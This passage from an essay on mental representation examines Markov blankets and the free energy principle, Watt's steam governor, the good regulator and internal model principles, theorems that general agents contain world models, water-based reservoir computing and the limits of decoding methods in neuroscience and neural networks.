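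Supporters of the principle conceded several points. Friston, Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied to Biehl and colleagues that the criticisms concerned an early formulation. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted that Aguilera and colleagues had found a real ambiguity about the motion of the average, but said they had misread how surprisal relates to free energy. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, judged Aguilera and colleagues' derivations largely correct but not fatal to the principle. He agreed that the usual version, which concerns states at a moment, is inappropriate for certain simple systems, and conjectured that a version about paths would do better.

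The house example suggests why. Someone who knows the wall's whole temperature history learns nothing more about the room from the outdoor air, because that history already includes whether the wall has been warming. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, now regards independence given the blanket's path as the proper definition of a boundary. His "sparse coupling conjecture" is that a blanket over paths implies a blanket over states in systems with enough dimensions and nonlinearity. The conjecture has only partial proofs. The house is not a counterexample, because it has only three variables and is linear.

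Recent work has not settled the matter. *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle* (2025) repeats the strong claim that persisting with an intact blanket is equivalent to inference about the outside. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) is more guarded, reporting that several works derive synchronisation between an agent and its environment from assumptions that include the existence of a synchronisation map, and that others have demonstrated cases where this synchronisation fails. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026) lists synchronisation as a condition in addition to the blanket, and sets up a computational test of the blanket condition on chemical spots that grow and divide. It is sensible to test one system at a time, since having a boundary and persisting does not guarantee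 either condition.

### Four readings of "belief"

Even if a system meets all the conditions, philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about what we explain by saying that its internal states have content.

Friston and colleagues give the most realist answer, which they call Markovian monism. They hold that there is fundamentally only one type of thing, and that any mental properties of a system with a Markov blanket are partly due to the blanket. Their argument uses two ways of measuring change. In the Gaussian example, if the blanket moves from 1 to 2, the expected internal state moves from 0.5 to 1, and the centre of the corresponding distribution over external states moves from 0.8 to 1.6. The physical change is also a change in a probability distribution about something else. On this view, content explains how physical forces can alter beliefs without any mysterious interaction between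 matter and mind.

The same two descriptions apply to the bathers and the gas bills. Friston and colleagues don't attribute experience to such systems. They use "sentience" to mean responsiveness to sensory impressions, and they call the simplest form of aboutness "as if" intentionality. They place protozoa and people on a spectrum according to whether a system has beliefs about the future and the consequences of its actions. This criterion is more promising, but it distinguishes people from clocks by their capacity to anticipate consequences, and the blanket contributes little to that distinction.

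A deflationary reading sets a weaker requirement for content. The philosopher Frances Egan argues that a computational theory of the brain needs only mathematical content, because a mechanism computes a function. When scientists say that it computes the distance of an object, they add an informal gloss that relates the function to a task. Ramstead, Friston and Inês Hipólito apply this idea to the free energy principle. They take the function to be free energy and argue that the pairing of internal states with distributions over external states provides the aboutness that Egan leaves to the gloss. Content would then explain how an organism's internal activity fits its surroundings, using only mathematics and physics.

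Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito concede that these beliefs are not true or false, since they record only how variables vary together. This concession is serious because they also require a theory of representation to allow for misrepresentation. The pairing gives each expected internal state the distribution that actually holds given the blanket, so it cannot be wrong. We could allow for error by applying the map to actual internal states and counting any mismatch with the external state as a mistake. In the Gaussian example, however, this gives a worse estimate than we would get by ignoring the internal state.

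Van Es (2021) argues in *Tools for Thought* that it is a mistake to confuse a scientist's model with a model that the organism uses. A researcher may write down variables for an animal and its environment, calculate how they depend on each other and find that free energy stays low. Showing that the animal contains or consults this model takes a further argument. Van Es is a realist about the covariation but an instrumentalist about the model, which he regards as a tool. On this view, saying that an internal state has content helps a scientist organise her description of the animal but explains nothing about what goes on inside it. He developed part of this case with Hipólito, who also co-wrote the deflationary account.

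Enactivists, who explain cognition through an organism's activity in its environment, object to the realist picture for a different reason. *A tale of two densities* (Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston, 2019) defends a milder version of their view, in which generative models are real but help control action and are not map-like representations of the world. Friston has therefore co-written realist, deflationary and enactive interpretations of the same mathematics, which is good evidence that the mathematics doesn't settle which is correct.

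Di Paolo and colleagues reject any alliance between enactivism and the free energy principle. A living thing produces its own parts and thereby separates itself from its surroundings, whereas a Markov blanket is a statistical partition that need not produce anything. They also object to the assumption of a steady state. As an animal grows and acquires habits, the variables that matter to it change, and so do the laws that govern its exchange with its environment. On their view, we explain behaviour by showing how an agent regulates this exchange over its history, and content derived from a fixed long-run distribution would leave that history out. Defenders of the principle could reply that a steady state is an approximation over a limited period. That may be reasonable for a cell over an hour but is harder to defend for a person over a lifetime.

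Part of the disagreement concerns the word "representation". Pezzulo and Sims (2021), in *Modelling ourselves*, identify four aspects of representation that different authors emphasise. The clocks fit two of them well, because each clock is separate from what it would represent and the two cycles have a similar structure. They fit the third, content, poorly, because nothing makes one clock's state correct or incorrect about the other. The fourth aspect is use in the absence of the thing represented. If we carry one clock into another room, it will keep time with the other for a while, so its state will still predict the other clock's state well, but nothing in the clock uses that state in place of the other clock.

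### What an "as if" description can settle

Friston's more cautious "as if" descriptions can still be useful. Light entering water bends as if it had chosen the quickest route, and students of optics use this fact to calculate its path. Nobody concludes that the light compared routes. The calculation works because it correctly describes how light behaves, whatever process produces that behaviour.

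Di Paolo and colleagues trace a similar ambiguity to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. In 1962 Ashby proposed letting a large system with fixed laws run until it settled, then dividing what was left into an "organism" and an "environment". The organism will seem remarkably good at surviving whatever the environment does to it, because only states that survive together remain. One could conclude that the organism is an artefact of where the observer drew the line. Friston's language of appearances also allows this reading.

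A related complaint is that anyone can draw a blanket around part of a system after the event and redescribe its behaviour as inference, which critics call the "Markov blanket trick". If the description would fit whatever the system did, the fact that it fits is not evidence that the system infers anything. The complaint goes too far if it implies that every system meets the conditions, since the house fails one of them. But when a system does meet them, it does so because of how its variables depend on one another, and many different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of dependence.

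*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) states that two objects with very different interiors but the same boundary statistics will interact with their environment in exactly the same way. For example, one of Huygens's clocks could be replaced with a sealed box that pushes the beam just as the clock did. Inside the box, a computer measures the beam's movements, stores an estimate of the other pendulum's position, and uses it to drive a motor. The box and the clock are indistinguishable from outside, and the same "as if" description fits both.

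An engineer who opened the box could tell it apart from the original clock. She could change the stored estimate without touching the beam or the other clock. The estimate would then be wrong, and the motor would push as though the distant pendulum were somewhere else. The original clock has no stored estimate to change. She could move its pendulum, but that would change only the clock's own position, not anything that stands for its neighbour's.

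## The steam governor and agents that control their surroundings

A steam governor's arms seem to stand in for the engine's speed, whereas Huygens's clock had no part that stood in for its neighbour. James Watt fitted governors to his engines in the 1780s to keep their speed steady as the load changed. If someone lifts a governor's arms by hand, the engine gets less steam, as it would if it were running too fast. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder nevertheless chose the governor as his main example of a system that controls something without representing it.

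### How the arms follow the engine

Gears connect the engine's flywheel to an upright spindle, which carries two hinged arms with a heavy ball at the end of each. As the spindle turns faster, the arms swing outwards and rise. A linkage from the arms then partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

At a constant speed, the arms settle at the angle where the outward swing of the balls balances gravity. If ψ is the angle between each arm and the vertical, φ the spindle's speed in radians per second, l the length of the arms and g the acceleration due to gravity, then

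cos ψ = g / (l φ²)

A spindle turning at 5 radians per second holds half-metre arms at about 38°, and one turning at 6 holds them at about 57°. Someone who could see only the arms could therefore calculate the speed. The method fails below about 4.4 radians per second, because the arms then hang straight down whatever the speed. It also fails briefly after a sudden change in speed. If the spindle jumps from 5 to 6 radians per second, the arms start at 38° and need time to rise.

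The angle predicts the load equally well. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, use a standard model in which the steam turns the flywheel with a torque of k cos ψ, where k is a constant, and the load resists with a torque G. The speed is steady when the two are equal, so

cos ψ = G / k

While the engine runs steadily, the angle gives both the speed and the load exactly, so the statistics give no reason to say that it is about one rather than the other. An engineer could separate the two by raising the boiler pressure, which increases k. This would change the angle that goes with a given load but not the angle that goes with a given speed.

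### A stand-in or a relay?

Van Gelder contrasted Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one, which would measure the flywheel's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and repeat. The computational governor would need internal symbols for speeds and pressures. Watt's governor does the same job without any of these steps, and van Gelder denied that its arm angle represents the speed.

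William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the angle of the governor's arms does represent the flywheel's speed. On his account, an internal state represents something if a process uses the state as a stand-in for that thing. The flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that the linkage could use. The valve therefore uses the arms' angle as a stand-in for the speed.

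Van Gelder pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel thinks this is only because the mechanism is so simple. To explain it to someone who didn't understand it, he says, we would start by pointing out that the arms register the engine's speed. That is true, but we could make the same point by saying that the speed determines the angle of the arms, and it is unclear what the word "represents" would add.

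Bechtel has a better reply to van Gelder's objection about timing. Van Gelder objected that the angle does not correlate properly with the speed, since it lags behind whenever the speed changes. Bechtel answers that a representation can be late and therefore partly wrong. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a radiation alarm that has only ever gone off by mistake. Its alarms still represent leaks because its purpose is to detect them. Similarly, arms that are still at 38° when the spindle has reached 6 radians per second misrepresent the speed. The governor has a standard of error, which Friston's soup lacked, because Watt built it for a purpose. A defender of representation in the brain would therefore need to find another source for that standard.

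Van Gelder's deepest objection was that "representation" is the wrong concept for a relationship as close as the one between the engine's speed and the angle of the governor's arms. The speed determines the angle, while the angle, through the valve, determines the speed. But one thing can stand for another even when each influences the other. If a driver sees from her speedometer that she is going too fast, she will brake, and the needle will fall. The needle represents her speed throughout, even though it has helped to change that speed.

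The philosopher William Ramsey raised a more serious difficulty in 2007, which he called the job description challenge. Anyone who calls an internal state a representation should be able to say what the state does as a representation. If the state only responds to one thing and causes another, it is a relay, and we can explain what it does without saying that it is about anything.

A bicycle's brake cable shows how demanding this is. The tension in the cable depends on how hard the rider squeezes the lever, and the brake pads respond to that tension. The maker put the cable there so the squeeze could slow the wheel. The cable meets Bechtel's conditions about as well as the governor's arms do, but nobody needs to say that its tension represents the squeeze. The arms differ from the cable in that they turn a speed into an angle, while the cable only passes on a pull, but gears and levers also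 turn one quantity into another.

The comparison also shows a limit of the intervention that distinguished the sealed box from Huygens's clock. If we hold the arms at 57° while the spindle turns at 5 radians per second, the valve closes as though the spindle were turning at 6. If a mechanic pulls the brake cable, the pads grip as though the rider had squeezed the lever. The system's response to moving an intermediate part shows only that the part is a cause, as every working relay is.

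The governor's angle is therefore a representation in Bechtel's sense but not in Ramsey's. Alistair Isaac argues that philosophers have given too much weight to intuitions about such simple systems. He thinks analogue computers are a better comparison for minds, particularly the MONIAC, a hydraulic machine from 1949. Its flows of water stood for flows of money in a national economy. The machine was not connected to the economy, so its water levels were not relays. An economist could open a valve to explore the possible effects of a hypothetical tax. The governor's arms cannot be used this way because they follow only the engine they are attached to.

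### Prediction error in a steam engine

Baltieri and colleagues chose the governor to test how much a description in terms of the free energy principle reveals. They treat it as if it were an agent that observes the arm angle ψ and expects it to be ψ₀, the angle at which the engine runs steadily under its present load. The agent's assumed model of what it observes is

ψ = x + z

rate of change of x = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

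Here x is a hidden state of the engine, z and w are random errors, and α sets how quickly x returns to ψ₀. The agent's best estimate of x is μ. Free energy then consists of two squared errors, each weighted by its precision (the inverse of the variance of the corresponding noise), plus a term that depends only on the precisions. The first error is the difference between ψ and μ, and the second is the difference between how μ changes and how the model implies it should change. The agent can reduce free energy by revising μ, which counts as perception, or by changing the angle, which counts as action.

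They then assume that α is very large, which forces μ to equal ψ₀ almost immediately. Only the equation for action remains:

rate of change of action = −c(ψ − ψ₀)

If c is sin ψ₀ × k/I, where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia, this is the textbook equation for small changes in the engine's speed. In this description, the governor minimises prediction error.

The fit is less impressive than it looks. Baltieri and colleagues chose the precision and the other constants to produce the match, as they acknowledge. Once μ equals ψ₀, no estimation is left. The expected angle ψ₀ also depends on the load, so connecting another machine to the engine changes ψ₀ before any part of the governor has moved. They derive the equation for the engine's speed but not the one for the swinging arms, even though the arms belong to the supposed agent.

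They remark that we could just as well call the engine the agent and say that it controls its observations of the governor. Bruineberg, one of the three, had earlier noted the same symmetry in the clocks. They conclude that the generative model is a tool for the observer, much as van Es argued, and that looking for it inside the governor would be a category mistake. The noise terms express the observer's uncertainty, and the large α is her assumption. If almost any system can be described this way, the description explains little about cognition, though they still value it as mathematics that connects several fields.

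Their example shows that successfully describing a system in this way is not evidence that it has an internal model. Some systems do have one, such as the computer in the sealed box, which stored an estimate.

### Does good control require a model?

Perhaps the governor must contain a model simply because it works. In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove something similar, that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning that the two match in structure. They concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment, so far as it succeeds in regulating for survival.

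The theorem concerns a regulator that responds to the state of a system, where the state and the response together produce an outcome. The best regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimising its entropy. Suppose a building can be cold, mild or hot, and its regulator can heat it, do nothing or cool it. The regulator keeps the temperature most constant by heating the building when it is cold, doing nothing when it is mild and cooling it when it is hot. If two responses to some state worked equally well, choosing between them at random would add complexity without improving the result. The best and simplest regulator therefore gives one fixed response to each state, and this assignment of responses to states is the "model" in the theorem.

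Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the regulator may assign the same response to every state. A lock-keeper who wants to hold the water below her gate at a constant level might do best to keep the gate shut whatever the river does. Her policy is perfectly successful and as simple as possible, but it contains no information about the river. Even when the responses differ, as in the building, the regulator needs only a table of what to do in each state, with nothing about how one state leads to another. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect a good regulator to respond consistently, which is a much weaker conclusion than its title suggests.

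Watt's governor doesn't meet the theorem's conditions anyway, because it could be more successful. Combining the two equations for the steady angle gives

φ² = g k / (l G)

so the speed varies with the inverse square root of the load. If the load increases by 10%, the engine settles at 1/√1.1 ≈ 0.953 of its former speed, a loss of about 4.7%. The heavier load needs more steam, the valve opens further only if the arms hang lower, and the arms hang lower only if the spindle turns more slowly.

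Making the governor more sensitive would reduce this error but not remove it, and the equations limit how sensitive an engineer can make it. After a disturbance, the engine settles only if the friction in the arms, multiplied by the speed lost per unit of extra load, exceeds a threshold that depends on the balls and the flywheel. Below the threshold, the engine keeps speeding up and slowing down.

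### Matching the disturbance

To remove the error, the engineer can add a second source of torque, u, which changes for as long as the speed is wrong:

rate of change of u = c × (target speed − actual speed)

This is an integrator, since u accumulates past errors and stops changing only when the speed is exactly on target. So if the combined system settles under any constant load within the engine's power, it settles at the target speed. At that point, u equals the difference between the present load and the load the original governor could carry at that speed.

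The internal model principle, which the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976, generalises this. To cancel every disturbance of some class completely, a controller must contain a process that can generate disturbances of that class. An integrator's output stays constant when the error is zero, so the integrator counts as a model of a constant load. If the load grew steadily, u would have to keep growing too. A single integrator would need a constant error in speed to do this, so the engineer would have to add a second integrator to remove the error. For a load that rose and fell in a regular rhythm, she would need an oscillator of the same frequency.

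The integrator's u is a better candidate for a representation than the arm angle. No part of the engine measures the load, but u comes to match it and keeps its value after the error has gone. When the load changes, u can be wrong for a while. If someone raises u by hand, the engine receives more steam than its load requires and speeds up until the error brings u back down. Unlike a relay's state, which depends on its current input, u depends on a history of errors. Still, calling this a "model" overstates it, because the integrator reproduces only the load's constancy and no other feature of its behaviour.

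Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, ask whether models of this kind have anything to do with the beliefs that cognitive scientists attribute to brains. They restate the principle for systems that change in steps. One self-contained system models another if a function f assigns each state x of the second to a state of the first, leaves none of the first system's states out, and satisfies

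f(next state after x) = next state after f(x)

Letting the modelled system take a step and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then letting the model take a step. Suppose a load passes through stages 1, 2, 3 and 4 and then returns to 1, while a controller alternates between states A and B. If f maps stages 1 and 3 to A, and stages 2 and 4 to B, the controller models the load. Its state indicates whether the stage is odd or even, but doesn't distinguish 1 from 3 or 2 from 4.

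Their version of the principle assumes that the whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays there, and that the controller then runs without responding to the plant, the thing it controls. It follows that the controller models the whole system, including itself. To conclude that it models only the environment, we must also assume that each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of everything else, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to justify. The assumption that the controller runs without responding to the plant is also strong. It fails for most real controllers, which have to keep correcting for noise to stay within a margin of error.

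They then reverse the function. When the controller is in A, the load may be at stage 1 or 3, and we can interpret this set of possible stages as the controller's belief. One step later, the controller is in B and the set contains 2 and 4, the stages that follow 1 and 3. Baltieri and colleagues prove that beliefs defined this way always change consistently with a version of Bayesian filtering, the standard method for tracking something that changes while it is out of sight. This version uses sets of possibilities instead of probabilities.

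It is an odd case of filtering, though, because the controller is assumed to run without input, so observations make no difference to its beliefs. Its possible beliefs also never overlap, so it cannot move from "1 or 3" to "1 or 2". These limits come from the control theorists' definition of a model, which the 2025 paper describes as too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view. The paper also stresses that f is part of a designer's or theorist's description, not a mechanism inside the controller. Where f pairs the states one to one, it also works backwards, so the environment models the controller as much as the controller models the environment, as with Huygens's clocks.

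### Agents that can pursue many goals

Watt built a single goal into the governor, but an agent that can pursue any goal it is given may need more information about its surroundings. Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, prove that a sufficiently capable agent must learn a model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested that an intelligent machine can do without one, because it can respond directly to the world and use the world as its own best model.

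"World model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictors of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators among the things researchers call world models. Richens and colleagues use the term for an estimate, with limited error, of the probability that a given action in one state leads to a given other state, so a record of the present state alone doesn't qualify.

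The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can see. Its transition probabilities never change, every state can be reached from every other, and at least two actions are available. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and alert her. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The theorem also assumes that the agent always does the same thing given the same goal and history, and that for every goal up to some depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. It makes no assumptions about how the agent was built or trained.

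To see how the model can be recovered, suppose that pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time. An experimenter gives the agent a goal that involves pressing the button 100 times. The agent can try to succeed either by having the door open at most r times or by having it open more than r times, and its choice of action shows which it is attempting. When r is 10, "more than 10" is almost certain to succeed. When r is 60, "at most 60" is almost certain to succeed. As the experimenter raises r, a perfect agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches the median number of openings, which is 30. The experimenter can then conclude from the agent's choices, without watching the door, that the probability is about 0.3.

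An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the estimate is less exact. The theorem limits the error:

|estimate − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

When P is 0.3 and the depth is 100, the error for a perfect agent is at most 0.065. For an agent that is guaranteed only half the best possible chance of success, the limit is 0.092, falling to 0.009 at a depth of 10,000. Even an agent this poor must contain an accurate model because, when the number of trials is large, one option is nearly certain to succeed and the other nearly certain to fail, unless r is very close to the median. An agent that often chose the wrong option would have almost no chance of success, and would miss even a low standard.

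For rare events, however, the limit can be more than four times the probability itself. If P is 0.001 and the depth is 100, the limit is 0.0045 even for a perfect agent, so the agent may treat the event as impossible or as several times more likely than it is.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals concern only the next state, even perfect performance does not constrain what the probabilities could be. To open the door with a single press, the agent has to know which button is most likely to work, but not whether that button works 90% of the time or 9%. The governor also falls outside the theorem, for similar reasons, since it responds to the present speed in pursuit of a single goal.

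They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on different amounts of random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. The error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the goal depth that the agents could manage. This suggests that the result doesn't require competence at every goal, at least in a very small environment.

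The theorem's procedure works for every agent and environment that meets the conditions, and the experimenter doesn't supply the answer. Friston, by contrast, fitted a separate decoder to each outer particle, using the motion he wanted to predict. The result also differs from the "as if" description of the governor. Decision theorists such as Leonard Savage showed that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it had beliefs and desires, but those beliefs need not be true. As Richens and colleagues note, we might fit beliefs even to an agent that acts at random. In their theorem, they measure success in the actual environment, so what the procedure recovers has to be approximately correct.

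It doesn't follow that the agent uses a model. The experimenter recovers the probabilities from the agent's policy, which is what it would do for each goal and history. An enormous table listing the agent's action in every case would have the same policy, so she would recover the same probabilities from it, although no part of the table describes what the button does. Richens and colleagues accept this, claiming only that the policy encodes a model, and they leave open whether the agent plans with it and what the agent knows. In the opening section's terms, they have shown that the information must be present, which is stronger than showing a correlation but doesn't establish representation.

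Another difficulty is that if the model must be nearly right, there is little room for misrepresentation. Richens and colleagues offer a variant in which the agent performs well by the standards of its own model, which may be false. The procedure then recovers that model, including its mistakes. But the variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it cannot prove that the agent has one.

The recovered model may also omit causes. If two features of the environment always change together, an agent can achieve its goals by knowing how they change, without knowing which one affects the other. It would need to know that if someone altered the environment so that the two no longer changed together.

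*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem, which assumed that the agent sees everything, to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random. It also shows that the agents can be less general than the original theorem required. The model that can be recovered from a randomising agent is less accurate.

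To find out whether an agent uses its model, a researcher would have to alter the agent's internal states, as the engineer could with the estimate in the sealed box. Richens and colleagues warn that this test may be circular, because expecting the agent to adapt sensibly to the change assumes that it has a causal model. Their warning applies if the researcher takes that sensible response for granted. If she instead predicts which action the change should produce, and the agent does something else, she has evidence against the model.

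## A bucket of water and a microprocessor

Researchers usually fit a decoder before attempting this kind of intervention, because fitting a decoder requires only recordings. But decoders can succeed on systems that few people would say represent anything, such as a tank of water.

### Recognising words from ripples

In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka, computer scientists at the University of Sussex, used water to tell the spoken words "zero" and "one" apart. According to *List of Physical Visualizations*, an online catalogue, they placed a transparent tank over an overhead projector and shook the water with four LEGO motors. They took 20 recordings of one person saying each word, split each recording into its frequencies, and used these to drive the motors, so each word produced its own sequence of ripples.

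A camera filmed the projected ripples at 320 × 240 pixels and five frames a second, and a computer removed noise from each frame and reduced it to 50 numbers (Maksymov 2023, *Analogue and Physical Reservoir Computing Using Water Waves*). Training changed only the last stage, a perceptron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and gives one of two answers depending on whether the total exceeds a threshold.

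The perceptron classified about 99% of its training examples correctly. When Fernando and Sojakka trained a perceptron on the sound data without the water, it classified about 75% correctly.

A simpler task they also tried shows what the water contributed. The apparatus had to output "yes" when exactly one of two motors was running. A perceptron can't do this from the motor signals a and b (1 for on, 0 for off). It must output "no" when both motors are off, so its threshold can't be below zero. It must output "yes" when either motor runs alone, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the sum of the weights also exceeds the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly outputs "yes" when both motors are on.

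In the tank, the two sets of waves interfere. Suppose that at some point the crests of one meet the troughs of the other, and that the brightness there depends on the square of the water's height. (The real optics are more complicated.) The brightness is then

(a − b)²

which is 1 if exactly one motor is on and 0 otherwise. The water has solved the problem at that point, and the perceptron only has to give that part of the image a large weight.

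Some of the recognition happened in the frequency analysis, before any water moved. The water then spread the differences between the words across the image, so that a weighted sum could separate the words. The labels that Fernando and Sojakka attached to the recordings determined which differences mattered. They could also have labelled the same recordings by loudness and trained a second perceptron on the same ripples without disturbing the first. The apparatus as a whole has some claim to represent the word, because it gives an answer that can be wrong by the standard its makers chose, but there is no such standard for the water alone.

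### Why decoding is often easy

In this method, called reservoir computing, engineers leave a complicated medium unchanged and train only a simple readout. *Liquid State Machines* (Maass, 2010) describes a version that computes with randomly connected circuits, or even with "found" physical objects.

Nakajima (2020), in *Physical reservoir computing*, says that the state of such an object must come to depend on the inputs it has received and not on how it started, and that different inputs must leave it in different states. He describes a proposal to compute with a cup of coffee, in which a camera films the surface and a computer reports how many sugar cubes have fallen in during the last two seconds. The computer needs no memory of its own if the present ripples differ according to the number of cubes.

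A leaky tub shows how a present state can record past inputs. Suppose a one-litre tub loses half its water every minute, after which someone may pour in half a litre. If the tub now holds 0.7 litres, someone has just poured, because otherwise it would hold at most 0.5. Without that half litre it would hold 0.2, so it held 0.4 a minute ago. That is less than 0.5, so nobody had poured then, and the tub held 0.8 a minute earlier. Any error in measuring the level doubles with each step back, so earlier pours are harder to work out.

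Nakajima connects the first condition to generalised synchrony, like that of Huygens's clocks. Anything that shaped the recent input to such a medium can leave a trace in it.

A short series of measurements often reveals far more about a source than any single measurement. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) illustrate this in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* with a theorem that Floris Takens published around 1980. Suppose n numbers specify the state of a hidden system, the state changes according to a fixed, smooth rule, and an observer measures one quantity at regular intervals. Under mild conditions, a window of 2n + 1 successive measurements contains a smooth copy of the hidden state. Different states produce different windows, so the observer can in principle work out the state from the window.

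A loop of string gives some idea of where 2n + 1 comes from. The string is one-dimensional, because one number specifies a position along it. If we drop it on a table, it may cross itself in a way that no small nudge will undo. In three dimensions, we can remove any crossing by lifting one strand slightly. Three is 2 × 1 + 1, and the same reasoning applies to states with more dimensions.

A weight on a spring needs fewer measurements than the theorem allows for. Its state consists of a position x and a velocity v, so n is 2 and five measurements are enough, but two will do. If the weight oscillates at ω radians per second, its position after a short time h is

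x(t + h) = x(t) cos ωh + (v(t)/ω) sin ωh

Rearranging this gives the velocity:

v(t) = ω [x(t + h) − x(t) cos ωh] / sin ωh

Suppose ω is 2 and the sensor reads the weight's position as 3 cm, then as 3.5 cm a quarter of a second later. The weight's velocity at the first reading was about 3.6 cm per second. The two readings determine this velocity exactly, even though the sensor never measured it.

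The spring also shows why the theorem needs conditions. If h is exactly half a period, the second position is always the first with its sign reversed, so neither it nor any later measurement adds information. A sensor that registered only the weight's distance from the centre would also fail, because its readings would be the same whether the weight was on the left moving left or on the right moving right.

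Suppose that a neural network receives successive positions of the weight and learns to predict the next one, and that a decoder can recover the velocity from the network's internal state. The velocity is a weighted sum of two inputs, so a decoder could recover it just as easily from the inputs themselves. Successful decoding therefore doesn't show that the network discovered velocity. Li and colleagues give Takens's theorem as a general warning against drawing such conclusions from decoding.

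The warning has limits because Takens assumed exact measurements and a system free of random disturbance. The copy of the state in his theorem may also be so folded that no simple decoder can read it, so a network that unfolds it has achieved something real.

Friston's patterns from the soup also combined measurements from different times, although Takens's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. The soup fluctuates randomly, and its 128 particles have 896 variables in total, so the theorem would require 1,793 measurements. Still, when parts of a system influence one another, a record of one part over time gives more information about the others than a snapshot would.

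Simple systems can also support forecasts. Maksymov reports a simulation of 125 bubbles in water, driven by sound that followed a chaotic series. A trained readout of the bubbles forecast the series with some success, although each bubble simply pulsed at its own frequency.

### A chip that engineers already understand

Neuroscientists can't easily check whether their methods mislead them, because nobody has a correct account of a brain to compare with the results. Jonas and Kording therefore tried popular neuroscience methods on a microprocessor in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, running the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor and remove any of them.

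They compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the most recently displayed point on the screen, much as a neuroscientist might compare a neuron's firing with the brightness of a stimulus. Some transistors' activity correlated strongly with brightness. A researcher who found neurons like this in a brain might have called them brightness cells. But engineers know how the chip works, and these transistors are only indirectly related to the picture. A program runs different instructions when it draws different things, so a transistor used in some of those instructions may correlate with brightness whatever its function is.

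The chip sometimes holds a number that stands for brightness. When a program loads a colour value to send to the display, part of the chip stores that value because the programmer intended it to. A correlation with brightness doesn't distinguish that part from a transistor that happens to be active at the same time.

Jonas and Kording also removed each transistor in turn and checked which games still ran. Removing some of them stopped one game but not the other two. Jonas and Kording say it would be misleading to conclude that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors, because the transistors form general-purpose circuits, such as those that add numbers. A calculator that can no longer carry a digit will still add 2 and 3 correctly but get 7 + 5 wrong. Someone who tested only those two sums might decide that the broken part was the "7 + 5" circuit.

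*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable from 2014, describes a milder version of this problem. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that the video card is damaged in all of the few that can't display video properly. She concludes that the card is necessary for video. She is right, but she still doesn't know how the card works. Her method finds the right part because the computer has a separate component for video, whereas the 6502 has no part dedicated to running Donkey Kong.

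A neuroscientist could object that the chip is an unfair test. Removing one transistor can disable a processor, while brains lose individual neurons without obvious harm. Brain areas also specialise more than the chip's circuits, which every program shares. Three games are a poor set of experiments, and someone who gave the chip carefully chosen sums might well find the adder. The screen also shows the chip's output, whereas vision researchers control what the animal sees and can rule out some accidental correlations.

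These are good reasons not to conclude that the same methods fail on brains. But the difficulty remains, because Jonas and Kording need only one well-understood system in which the methods produce convincing but wrong answers. Anyone who relies on the methods elsewhere has to explain why they are more reliable there. The mere fact that a brain is not a chip doesn't explain this, though controlled stimuli and better-chosen tasks partly do.

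### Comparing a decoder with simpler explanations

Researchers who study neural networks have developed several comparisons to check how much of a decoder's success comes from the network. Li and colleagues include some of these comparisons in their definition of a world model.

A researcher can fit the same type of decoder to the raw input. If it works equally well there, the system may have done nothing useful to make the information available. This matters for networks trained on text, because tables of which words tend to occur together already contain a rough linear model of relationships such as the one between a country and its capital. The data processing inequality implies that a network cannot add information about the world to what its input contains, so the comparison tests only whether the network has made that information easier to decode.

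The bucket passes this test, since the perceptron did much better with the ripples than with the sound data, even though the water had learned nothing. So a researcher should also fit the decoder to an untrained copy of the system, or to a random function of the input. If the decoder succeeds there too, almost any complicated mixing of the input would have been enough. This comparison is easy for an artificial network, whose weights an engineer can randomise, but nobody can do the same to a monkey's brain. It also tests only whether training made the difference, and a system can represent something without having learned to, as the chip does when it stores a colour value.

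The decoder itself may also be doing the work. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If the real task is to identify each word's part of speech, the control task gives every distinct word a randomly chosen label, which it keeps throughout. The labels follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to memorise them. They define

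selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

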